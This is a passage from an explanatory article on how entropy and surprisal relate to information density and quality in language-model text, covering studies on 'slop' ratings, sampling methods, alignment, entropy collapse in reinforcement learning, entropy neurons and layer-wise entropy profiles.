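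The pseudorandom generator shows why the time limit matters. It stretches a short random seed, here 100 digits, into a long sequence. A program with unlimited time could try every seed and calculate the exact probability of any sequence, but one with a realistic limit can't distinguish the output from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer with such a limit, the output of a secure generator has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

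Epiplexity therefore handles several of the hard cases better. Random strings have high entropy and low epiplexity, and simple repeated patterns have little of either. A proof can be informative for a reader with limited time, because deriving its result from the premises may take longer than the reader has.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate epiplexity from their training. The simpler of their two methods adds up how far the model's average surprisal is above its final value during training. Suppose a model reads four blocks of 1,000 tokens with average surprisals of 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits per token. These exceed the final value by 3, 1, 0 and 0 bits per token, so the estimate is 4,000 bits. For random characters, the average surprisal barely falls, so the estimate is close to zero. This method relies on a heuristic argument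 to separate structure from noise. The other method, which trains one model on text generated by another, is more rigorous but harder to compute. The simpler method usually gives larger estimates, but the two often rank datasets similarly.

These estimates apply to whole datasets, and epiplexity typically grows with the amount of data, so it isn't a ready-made score for a single chatbot answer. Finzi and colleagues report that epiplexity correlates with how well models handle new kinds of data, but they stress that it doesn't show whether the structure is useful for a particular task. The definition also doesn't refer to truth, so a detailed and consistent atlas of an invented country could have as much learnable structure as an atlas of a real one.

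### Expert judgments of "slop"

For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 experts to define "slop", a popular name for low-quality text that seems to come from an AI system. Low information density is a common complaint about such text. Eleven of the experts worked in language technology or writing, and the others in machine learning, engineering, linguistics or philosophy. Nine of the 19 mentioned relevance, seven factual accuracy, seven repetition and five density.

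The answers led to a taxonomy of seven codes:

| Theme | Codes |
|---|---|
| Information utility | Density, relevance |
| Information quality | Factuality, bias |
| Style quality | Structure, coherence, tone |

The density code is for wordy passages that convey little, such as filler and statements that would fit almost any context. The structure code covers repetition and formulaic patterns, and the tone code includes unnatural, long-winded or needlessly complex language.

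Five professional copy-editors tried out the taxonomy, and three of them annotated the main material. The material was news articles, averaging 871 words, and models' answers to search queries, averaging 55 words. The articles included human originals and versions by Claude, GPT-4o and o1-pro, some written with instructions to avoid obvious signs of AI writing. Each of the three editors read 71 articles and 41 answers, including 45 articles and 10 answers that all three read. They first decided whether a text was slop overall, then highlighted the faulty passages and assigned codes to them.

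The editors hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Shaib and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement was no better than chance. For the overall slop label, kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 across pairs of editors. For the density code, it was 0.17. But Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement, was 0.55 for density, and Shaib and colleagues consider values above 0.5 dependable.

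AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. Suppose two editors each apply a code to 10 of 100 texts, but only two texts get the code from both. The editors agree on those two and on the 82 that neither coded, which makes 84. With kappa, chance agreement is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 and the score is 0.11. With AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the score is 0.80. Kappa can be misleadingly low for rare labels, but the high AC1 in this example comes mainly from texts in which neither editor saw a problem.

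The density code shows a similar pattern. One pair of editors had an AC1 of 0.94, but the code's prevalence for this pair was only 7.3%. For the two pairs that included the third editor, prevalence was about 50%, and AC1 was only 0.23 and 0.30. The overall AC1 of 0.55 is therefore weak evidence that editors can reliably recognise low density.

Density helped to predict the slop label. In a regression on all the texts, each of the seven codes was a significant predictor. Relevance had the largest coefficient (0.06), followed by density and tone (0.05 each). Density was also significant for the news articles alone, but factual errors and poor structure were the strongest predictors for the short answers. The results also varied between editors. Density was the only significant code for one editor, and no code was significant for another. The same editors supplied both the codes and the overall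 label, so an editor who had already decided that a text was slop may have looked harder for faults.

Automatic measures predicted the editors' labels poorly. Shaib and colleagues tested several sets of features with two linear classifiers. Across both kinds of text, the best set contained only syntactic features, such as the depth of sentence structures and the length of noun phrases. Its AUROC was 0.64 (±0.06) with one classifier and 0.68 (±0.09) with the other. Entropy was in another set, with measures such as compression ratios, text length and readability scores. That set did worse than the syntactic set overall, but it did best of all the sets on the news articles alone. Since the classifiers combined all the features in a set, we can't tell from these scores how much entropy contributed.

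Language models were no better at identifying slop. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the editors' guide but labelled only 3% to 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors labelled about 35%. The models' kappa values were close to zero. Newer models might do better, but the low agreement between the editors limits how well any judge can match all of them.

### Does higher entropy mean lower or higher density?

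Shaib and colleagues calculated token entropy with GPT-2 and took a higher mean as a sign of *lower* information density. This reverses Shannon's definition, under which more surprisal per token means more information per token. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) follow Shannon in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, stating that less predictable text conveys more information. Researchers studying models' reasoning also tend to treat higher entropy as a sign of richer information.

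Two examples show why higher entropy does not always mean more content or better writing. Suppose that after "The decision depends on various", a model gives "factors", "elements", "aspects" and "considerations" a probability of 1/4 each, and that after "The train leaves at", it does the same for "four", "five", "six" and "seven". The entropy is 2 bits in both cases, and so is the surprisal of whichever word appears. But the four nouns mean much the same, whereas a traveller needs to know which of the four times is correct.

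Higher entropy could indicate lower density when a text is so vague that almost anything could come next. A precise argument often narrows down what can follow. But this interpretation gives the wrong result for clichés. The editors' guide's example of low-density writing begins "In today's fast-paced modern world of cutting-edge technology and innovation". A language model can easily predict such stock phrases, so their entropy is probably low, and the text would count as dense. A sentence repeated a hundred times would also count as denser than the sentence on its own.

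Under Shannon's interpretation, clichés and repetition correctly count as low in information, but random characters count as the highest, and needless variation in wording also counts as information. The interpretation is most plausible for comparing coherent texts of the same kind, where more of the remaining uncertainty is likely to be about the content.

The classifiers in the slop study can't show which interpretation is right. A logistic regression learns from the data whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted chance of slop, so reversing the sign of every entropy value would leave its AUROC unchanged.

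GPT-2 did not write the news articles, so its token entropy can also differ from the articles' surprisal. Shaib and colleagues describe both quantities as their measure of density, which makes their interpretation harder to assess.

### Probability and quality

Text quality may be highest at some intermediate entropy, although both interpretations assume that the relationship runs in one direction. Meister and colleagues point out that a language model's most probable text is often not its best, even though the model learns from human writing. Methods that search for high-probability text tend to produce dull and generic stories, and in machine translation the most probable output is often an empty string. Random sampling produces less probable text that can be much better.

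Their explanation is the expected information hypothesis, which holds that text seems human-like when its total surprisal is close to the average for natural texts (their entropy). Text with much less information may bore readers, and text with much more may be hard for them to process.

In the toy language from the first section, where A, B, C and D have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the most probable three-token text is not a typical one. Three-token texts have an expected surprisal of 5.25 bits, with a standard deviation of about 1.44 bits. The most probable text, AAA, has only 3 bits, which is more than one standard deviation below the average. ACB, with 6 bits, is within one standard deviation of the average, and DDD, with 9 bits, is far above it.

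Meister and colleagues tested the hypothesis on English stories by GPT-2 and news summaries by BART, another early language model. They generated texts with several methods, including greedy search, which always takes the most likely token, and beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. Other methods sampled at random, sometimes from only the most likely tokens. Five people rated each text, for a total of more than 3,000 rated examples. The researchers estimated the entropy for each prompt by averaging the total surprisal of 100 random samples from the model.

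The surprisals of the human texts and the highest-rated model texts clustered around this entropy, falling within one standard deviation of it significantly more often than those of random samples. Texts inside this range also received significantly higher ratings on average than texts outside it. Dividing surprisal by text length gave a similar pattern.

The lowest-rated texts mostly had much less information than the entropy, which supports the hypothesis's claim that very predictable text is poor. The experiment provided less evidence about text with too much information, because most of the methods favoured probable text. Meister and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

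### Locally typical sampling

The finding that quality peaks when surprisal is near the entropy led to new ways of choosing tokens. One of them, locally typical sampling, ranks the possible tokens at each step by |s(x) − H|, the distance between a token's surprisal and the entropy of the current distribution. It keeps the closest tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, then samples from them in proportion to their probabilities.

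In the toy language, the entropy H is 1.75 bits. B has a surprisal of 2 bits, which is 0.25 bits from the entropy. A is 0.75 bits from it, and C and D are each 1.25 bits from it. With a threshold of 0.7, the program keeps B and A, and their probabilities become 1/3 and 2/3. With a threshold of 0.2, it keeps only B and excludes A, the most likely token. Nucleus sampling, a better-known method that adds tokens from most to least probable, would keep only A at this threshold.

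Locally typical sampling favors tokens whose information content is close to the entropy, but the evidence from Meister and colleagues concerns whole texts. A text's total information content can be typical because very predictable and very surprising words balance out. Human writers may need both kinds of words, and ratings of whole texts don't show whether every token's information content should be close to the entropy.

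### Probability and reward in aligned models

Chatbots usually receive further training that makes them produce answers people prefer, a process known as alignment. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, studied how this affects the relationship between probability and quality. In a common method, a reward model, which learns from human preferences, gives each text y a score r(y). The ideal result of the training is a new distribution that favours high scores without moving too far from the original model's distribution p:

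p₊(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The constant β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives a plain answer a probability of 0.8 and a helpful answer 0.2. If the reward multiplies the weight of the helpful answer by 8 and leaves the other unchanged, the weights are 0.8 and 1.6, so Z is 2.4. Dividing by Z gives new probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The helpful answer has a surprisal of 2.32 bits under the original model and 0.58 bits under the aligned one.

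Taking logarithms of the formula shows where the trade-off comes from:

−log p(y) = −log p₊(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

In a large sample from the aligned model, the average of −log p₊(y) is close to that model's entropy, which is constant. A sample with a higher average reward therefore has a higher average surprisal under the original model. In the example, the aligned model's entropy is 0.92 bits, the average reward term is 2 bits and log₂ Z is 1.26 bits. The average surprisal under the original model is therefore 0.92 + 2 − 1.26 = 1.66 bits, up from 0.72 bits before alignment.

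Both averages approach fixed values as the sample grows, so the equation alone doesn't show how far a developer could trade one for the other. Tan and colleagues show that the choice of sampling method can change the balance between the two, and they report the trade-off in both openly available aligned models and artificial data. They also predict and observe Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship among individual items can reverse when the items are grouped. A correlation across single answers therefore may not hold across collections of answers.

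Meister and colleagues measured quality by human ratings of texts, whereas Tan and colleagues used the reward model's score. Shaib and colleagues cite research showing that reward models give too much weight to length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. If so, texts with higher rewards can have more of the faults that Shaib and colleagues' editors marked as slop.

### Surprisal and human ratings of informativeness

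Chen and colleagues compared surprisal with human judgments of content more directly, in debates and community meetings. Raters scored each contribution from 1 (adds nothing) to 4 (introduces a valuable new idea or perspective). They saw a summary of the earlier discussion and the three preceding contributions so they could judge what was new. The table shows how strongly several automatic measures correlated with the average ratings.

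| Measure of a contribution | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| New or updated claims, counted only in relevant contributions | 0.726 |
| New or updated claims | 0.720 |
| Number of claims | 0.713 |
| Length in tokens | 0.697 |
| Total surprisal | 0.678 |
| Number of names of people, places, organisations and similar | 0.466 |

Total surprisal, calculated with the small model Llama-3.2-3B, did slightly worse than counting tokens. It rises with length, like the caption totals in the previous section, so much of the correlation may reflect length. The comparison used only total surprisal, so it does not test whether contributions with more surprisal *per token* seemed more informative.

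The differences at the top of the table are small too. The raters' summaries came from the same record of claims that the program used for its counts, which may have favoured the claim counts. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with ratings by GPT-5, which read the full transcript. The claim counts still did best, at 0.713 or higher, but total surprisal (0.691) was now slightly ahead of length (0.687). Surprisal and length are about equally good predictors in this material.

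Other raters scored the novelty and relevance of each contribution separately. Both scores improved predictions of the overall ratings beyond length alone. A third score, for how broad the contribution's implications were, added little.

In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 score individual claims on the same three aspects and tried different ways of combining the scores. The lowest of the three scores matched the human ratings better than the average did, which suggests that a strength in one aspect does not make up for a weakness in another. Under this rule, random characters in the middle of a debate would get the lowest score for informativeness, however high their surprisal, because they have nothing to do with the topic.

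## What sets the entropy of a model's output?

The same model can produce high-entropy or low-entropy output, depending on its sampling settings. Training and individual components inside the network also affect entropy. Researchers can alter each of these directly, which gives better evidence about causes than correlations between entropy and quality do.

### Temperature

A language model first computes a score for every token, known as a logit. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides the results by their sum. Temperature is a setting that divides all the logits by a number T beforehand. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

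p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T)

The sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and no temperature changes the ranking of the tokens. Halving the temperature to 1/2 squares each probability before rescaling. For the toy distribution 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8, the squares are 16/64, 4/64, 1/64 and 1/64. Dividing each by their sum, 22/64, gives new probabilities of 16/22, 4/22, 1/22 and 1/22, and the entropy falls from 1.75 to about 1.19 bits. At a temperature of 2, it rises to about 1.94 bits. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1 and the entropy approaches zero. As T grows, the entropy approaches 2 bits, the maximum for four tokens.

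The average surprisal of a long output matches this entropy only if the recorded probabilities reflect the temperature. Surprisal calculated from the original probabilities would average 16/22 × 1 + 4/22 × 2 + 2/22 × 3 ≈ 1.36 bits for tokens drawn from the toy example at a temperature of 1/2, instead of 1.19.

### Alignment training and the branching factor

Alignment training makes a model's output much more predictable. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, the exponential of the entropy per token:

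B = exp(H(Y)/N)

H(Y) is the total entropy, in nats, of outputs that are N tokens long. The branching factor gets its name from picturing generation as a tree in which each token choice selects a branch. Three-token texts in the toy language have an entropy of 5.25 bits, the same as that of 2^5.25 ≈ 38 equally likely texts. A tree with 3.36 branches at each of three steps has the same number of endpoints, so the branching factor is 3.36. The branching factor is also the model's perplexity on its own output.

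Yang and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with their aligned versions. The main comparison used models with 8 to 70 billion parameters from Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. The tasks were exam questions, news articles, stories, writing with certain words banned, and continuing strings of random characters. For each prompt, they drew 50 outputs at a temperature of 1, using nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which excludes the least likely tokens. They averaged the token entropies of short outputs and used average surprisal for long ones, where the two measures are nearly equal.

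The aligned models' branching factor was typically lower than the base models' by a factor of 2 to 5. In some cases, it fell from 12 to 1.2 at the first positions of the output, which is a drop in entropy from about 3.6 to 0.26 bits per token. Alignment affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. Since each aligned model was trained from its base model, the comparison is close to an experiment on alignment training as a whole.

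It is less clear which stage of training matters most. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open model, training on example answers reduced the branching factor for stories by 42.3%, and training on preferences reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%. In another set of public models, training on example answers reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and two methods of preference training each reduced it further, to 2.17.

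The branching factor also tends to fall during a response, even when the model is continuing random characters. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of the context with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. This happened in both base and aligned models, so the decline does not require alignment. The preceding text therefore affects entropy, but coherent text by another writer might have a smaller effect than random tokens, which are incoherent as well as unfamiliar.

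Yang and colleagues suggest that alignment mainly steers a model towards stylistic openings such as "Sure", after which the base model's continuations are already predictable. They tested this by letting the base version of Llama-3-70B write most of each answer. Whenever its most likely token had a low probability, the smaller aligned model Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a word instead. Most of these substitutions came early, and the branching factor fell. A few words from an aligned model can therefore make a base model more predictable without changing its weights. The experiment doesn't show that alignment training works only this way, especially since the substitutions occurred where the base model was most uncertain.

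A lower branching factor leaves fewer plausible tokens to choose from, so Yang and colleagues expected sampling settings to affect aligned models less. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on science and maths questions when models reason before answering. DeepSeek-R1-Distill was trained to write long chains of thought.

| Model | Temperature 0.6, threshold 0.9 | Temperature 1, threshold 0.9 | Temperature 1, no threshold |
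|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0 | 72.0 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5 | 77.5 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0 | 47.0 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0 | 57.5 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3 | 62.7 | 59.7 |

Each aligned model lost less accuracy than its base version. But the small aligned Llama still lost about a fifth of its accuracy, a slightly larger share than the large base model lost, so alignment doesn't make every model insensitive to sampling.

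The factor of 2 to 5 doesn't hold in every setting either. On the same kind of questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the large base model and 1.28 for its aligned version. The gap is probably small partly because the temperature was lower, but the task also differed from most of those in the main comparison.

### Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning

Many developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train models to reason. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the correct answers more likely. A common method, GRPO, gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about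 0.43. The correct answers then have an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58.

During this training, a model's token entropy often falls close to zero, a pattern researchers call entropy collapse. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports it in 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding problems. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same pattern in a search agent, whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

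Cui and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted the relationship between accuracy R and token entropy H, in nats:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Since exp(H) is the effective number of choices per token, the formula means that accuracy falls linearly as that number rises. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, accuracy is 30% with two effective choices per token, 40% with 1.5 and 50% with one. Accuracy can't exceed the last value, b − a, because entropy can't fall below zero.

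Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding. Three training algorithms gave the same curve. But entropy fell and accuracy rose throughout these runs, so a good fit doesn't show that the loss of entropy caused the gains. Cui and colleagues also caution that the relationship may not be universal, because studies with other models or training data have found different patterns.

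### Why rewards reduce entropy

There is a mathematical reason for the fall. If training changes the logit of each possible token by a small amount Δz, the entropy at that position changes by approximately:

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz)

The covariance is positive when training mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. In the toy distribution, raising only A's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy from 1.75 to about 1.71 bits. Raising only C's logit by the same amount increases the entropy to about 1.77 bits. In general, raising one token's logit lowers the entropy if the token's surprisal is below the current entropy, and increases it if the surprisal is above the current entropy.

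A model's likely answers are correct more often than its unlikely ones, so rewarding correct answers usually favours already likely tokens. Cui and colleagues confirmed that the covariance stayed positive during training and tracked the rate at which entropy fell. It was higher for easy problems, where the model's confidence is a better guide to correctness.

A few tokens accounted for much of the effect. At the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Cui and colleagues therefore tried two changes to GRPO, both of which kept entropy higher. Clip-Cov ignores a small random selection of high-covariance tokens, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. The table shows average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks, in percent.

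| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

These interventions show that the training method affects both entropy and accuracy, but not that higher entropy caused the better results. Cui and colleagues also tried rewarding entropy directly. One setting kept entropy stable but did not improve on the other methods, and a stronger one made entropy rise out of control.

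*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) objects that Cui and colleagues' estimate of entropy change treats different states as equivalent. The formula above compares alternative tokens at one position, whereas Clip-Cov and KL-Cov compare tokens from many positions in a batch. The paper also argues that the method may penalise tokens useful for exploration.

The limits on each training update also affect entropy. With the usual limits, training stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its previous value, and stops lowering it at 0.8 times. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore reach only 0.012 before the limit applies, while one at 0.5 can reach 0.6. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it. These limits can therefore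 cause part of the entropy collapse, in addition to any effect of learning which answers are correct.

### Does better reasoning require lower entropy?

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can improve without losing entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an extra reward for entropy that applied only when entropy fell below its initial level. After an early dip, entropy returned to around that level, while accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition kept rising and eventually exceeded that of a model trained without the extra reward, whose entropy had collapsed. This shows that a model can become more accurate without a lasting fall in entropy. It doesn't refute Cui and colleagues' formula, which they claimed only for training without such interventions.

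Jin and colleagues found a rank correlation between entropy and accuracy of −0.89 on a coding benchmark, but 0.42 on AIME 2024 and 0.63 on an instruction-following test. On four other maths benchmarks, the correlations were between −0.15 and 0.09. If the formula applied generally, the correlation would be −1 on every benchmark, because lower entropy would always go with higher accuracy.

Entropy collapse can still be harmful. Before training, the model usually gave correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. After training, it gave both higher probabilities, and the gap between them was smaller. Penalising entropy during training worsened this problem, and rewarding entropy reduced it. Less varied training data also led to lower entropy, although a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000.

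*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training methods on two sizes of Qwen2.5 and found no consistent relationship between entropy and accuracy. In the smaller model, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies but the highest average accuracy, 27.75%. In the larger model, Clip-Cov's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. GTPO reduced entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the two models still solved 61% and 71% of MATH500 problems. Each method had only one training run per model size, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

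Yu and colleagues argue that total entropy mixes useful and useless kinds of variety. They separate it according to whether the final answer is correct:

H(Y) = H(R) + p₊ H(Y | correct) + p₋ H(Y | wrong)

A model's output entropy is H(R), the uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct, plus the entropies of the correct and wrong solutions, weighted by their probabilities p₊ and p₋. Suppose a model is right half the time, and chooses evenly among 4 solutions when it is right and among 16 when it is wrong. Its entropy is 1 + 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 4 = 4 bits. If training removes all the wrong solutions and keeps the 4 correct ones, the entropy falls to 2 bits. It also falls to 2 bits if the model is still wrong half the time but has only 1 correct and 4 wrong solutions left. The same drop in entropy can therefore come from better accuracy or from a loss of variety with no gain in accuracy.

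In the trained models, wrong answers had higher token entropy than correct ones in all 12 combinations of method and model size. When Yu and colleagues compared answers to the same questions, the difference was statistically clear in 10 of the 12. Training may therefore have lowered entropy partly by reducing the number of wrong answers. But the models' correct solutions also lost some variety in strategy wherever the researchers could measure it.

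These results cast more doubt on the formula linking entropy to accuracy than on the explanation of how training lowers entropy. Apart from the failed run, the covariance correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between checkpoints in 95.5% of cases. Because training can change entropy this much, an alarm threshold may need to be reset after each training run.

### Entropy neurons

Some components of a network adjust entropy as the model runs. At each position in the text, the model stores its intermediate results in a list of numbers, or vector, and each layer adds to this vector. A neuron is a unit in a layer that adds a fixed pattern to the vector, in an amount that depends on the input. A final normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size, and a large matrix turns it into logits.

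*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes "entropy neurons" in the final layer, whose output weights are large but have almost no direct effect on the logits. These neurons write to directions in the residual stream that the output matrix maps almost to zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions in its 768-dimensional residual stream. Writing to them makes the residual stream vector longer, so the normalisation step shrinks its other components. This brings the logits closer together and flattens the output distribution.

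Suppose the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a part of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length grows from 3 to 5. After normalisation, the part that affects the logits is 3/5 as large as it would be without the neuron, and so are the differences between logits. This has the same effect as a temperature of 5/3. In the toy language, the entropy would rise from 1.75 to about 1.91 bits, but A would remain the most likely token.

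To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activity at its average value and measured how the model's surprisal changed, then repeated the test with the normalisation scale held constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference for ordinary neurons but removed much of the effect for entropy neurons, which shows that entropy neurons act through the normalisation step. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, so other mechanisms must account for the rest.

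Entropy neurons can limit a model's surprisal when it is confidently wrong. The strongest such neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly increased the surprisal of tokens the model predicted correctly, but prevented very high surprisal on its confident mistakes. In one text, the model predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron lowered the surprisal of the different token that followed.

Stolfo and colleagues also gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each immediately repeated. Entropy fell sharply during the second copy, which the model could predict from the first, and the activity of several entropy neurons changed. When the researchers prevented the strongest neuron from exceeding its average activity in the first copy, entropy in the second copy fell by up to a further 70%. The neuron had therefore been keeping entropy higher. Limiting some of the other entropy neurons slightly raised entropy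 instead.

They also traced what activates this neuron. Models contain "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Disabling three of these heads brought the neuron's activity in the second copy close to its level in the first. The two interventions show that induction heads activate the neuron and that the neuron raises entropy. The neurons behaved similarly on repeated phrases in ordinary web text.

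Stolfo and colleagues identified another group of neurons that shift probabilities towards or away from each token's overall frequency. Unlike entropy neurons, they directly raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. A model's entropy can therefore change in several ways, and an entropy value alone doesn't show which one caused the change.

### Entropy from layer to layer

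Researchers can also calculate entropy before the model has finished processing a token. The logit lens applies the model's final decoding step to an earlier layer's output vector, which gives a provisional distribution over the next token. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) calculates the entropy of this distribution at every layer. These values form the model's entropy profile for that token, which might be 8, 5, 6 and 2 bits in a four-layer model.

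Ali and colleagues interpret a rise in entropy between layers as adding candidate tokens and a fall as removing them. To check this, they counted how many of the most likely tokens were needed to reach a total probability of 0.6. In four models, the rank correlation between changes in this count and changes in entropy was between 0.74 and 0.88. The entropy profile is therefore a reasonable summary of how many candidates remain, although it doesn't show which ones.

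Entropy can rise from one layer to the next. In *Probing Information Distribution in Transformer Architectures through Entropy Analysis*, Buonanno, Rivetti and colleagues (2025) examined three sizes of GPT-2 on 4,626 text samples of 40 tokens each. Predictions became more accurate with each layer, and entropy fell as the model received more context. But in the medium and largest versions, entropy rose slightly in the last layers. Buonanno and colleagues suggest that these layers keep more alternatives open. Entropy neurons could contribute to this rise, but the study did not alter any components to test this.

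Profiles also differ between models and tasks. Ali and colleagues compared 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and found that the profiles grouped by family rather than size. GPT models started with high entropy that gradually fell, whereas Llama models started low, rose to a long plateau and fell near the end. A simple classifier could use the profiles to tell whether a model was continuing a story, counting words or identifying the main idea, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98. This shows that profiles contain information about the task, but not that changes in entropy help the model perform it. The differences between profiles have led researchers to look in middle layers for signs of jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safety training.

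Ali and colleagues skipped the layers with the largest rises or falls in entropy while six models answered multiple-choice questions. In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. In three of the four Gemma models, skipping layers where entropy rose was also more harmful than skipping those where it fell, but the reverse was true in the fourth.

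Skipping a layer removes everything it contributes, so these results show that the layers matter, but not that they matter because of their effect on entropy. Ali and colleagues also skipped random layers for comparison, which controls for the number of layers skipped but not for their position. The layer with the largest rise in entropy may be at an early point in the network where any disruption is harmful. A more direct test would change only the entropy at that layer and preserve the ranking of the candidates.

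## Is model-written text denser or thinner than human writing?

Model-written text usually has lower surprisal than human writing when a language model scores it. Studies have reached conflicting results on whether it is also easier to compress, and in one collection the two measures gave opposite results for the same texts.

### Five comparisons from 2026

Scharringhausen compared essays by 18 models with the Open American National Corpus, which contains American English of all genres. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite news articles and compared each rewrite with its original.

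Three other studies used gzip. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* compared human and model continuations of the same passages. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, analysed PAN, COLING and Ghostbuster, three collections for testing detectors of model-written text. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, measured 200 texts from a similar collection, M4. Most of the model-written texts in their data came from Bloomz, an open model released in 2022.

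| Study | Human text | Model text | Measure | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharringhausen | Written part of the corpus | Essays by 18 models | Entropy rate from counts | 0.716 | 0.618 |
| Cekini and colleagues | 496 news articles | Rewrites by GPT-5.6 Terra | Surprisal per token | 2.952 | 2.755 |
| *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* | Continuations of 466–489 words | Six versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 | gzip ratio | Higher | Lower |
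| Pudasaini and colleagues | PAN: essays, news, fiction | GPT-4o and others | gzip ratio | 0.489 | 0.482 |
| Pudasaini and colleagues | COLING: mostly informational texts | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Claude and others | gzip ratio | 0.591 | 0.542 |
| Pudasaini and colleagues | Ghostbuster: essays, stories, news | GPT-3.5 and Claude | gzip ratio | 0.485 | 0.463 |
| Creanga and Dinu | M4: web and academic texts | Mostly Bloomz | gzip ratio | 0.541 | 0.587 |
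| Creanga and Dinu | The same | The same | GPT-2 perplexity | 40.0 | 30.2 |

### Predictability

Scharringhausen had too little text for long contexts, which makes his estimates too low, but this probably doesn't explain why the models scored lower than people. The human sample had 11.5 million words, compared with about 91 million for the models, so the shortage should have lowered the human estimate more.

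The prompts are a more likely explanation. Each one asked for an essay about an item from a list, such as a capital city, a mammal or a European apple. All 18 models wrote about the same items at several temperatures, so the pooled text contains many essays on each item. Phrases that recur across these essays lower the entropy rate of the pool, even if each essay is as varied as a human one. The human corpus mixes genres and lacks this built-in repetition.

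The method also seems to miss much of the variation in model text. The estimates for one group of models stayed between 0.433 and 0.475 at temperatures from 0.3 to 1, with no clear trend, even though temperature directly changes token entropy.

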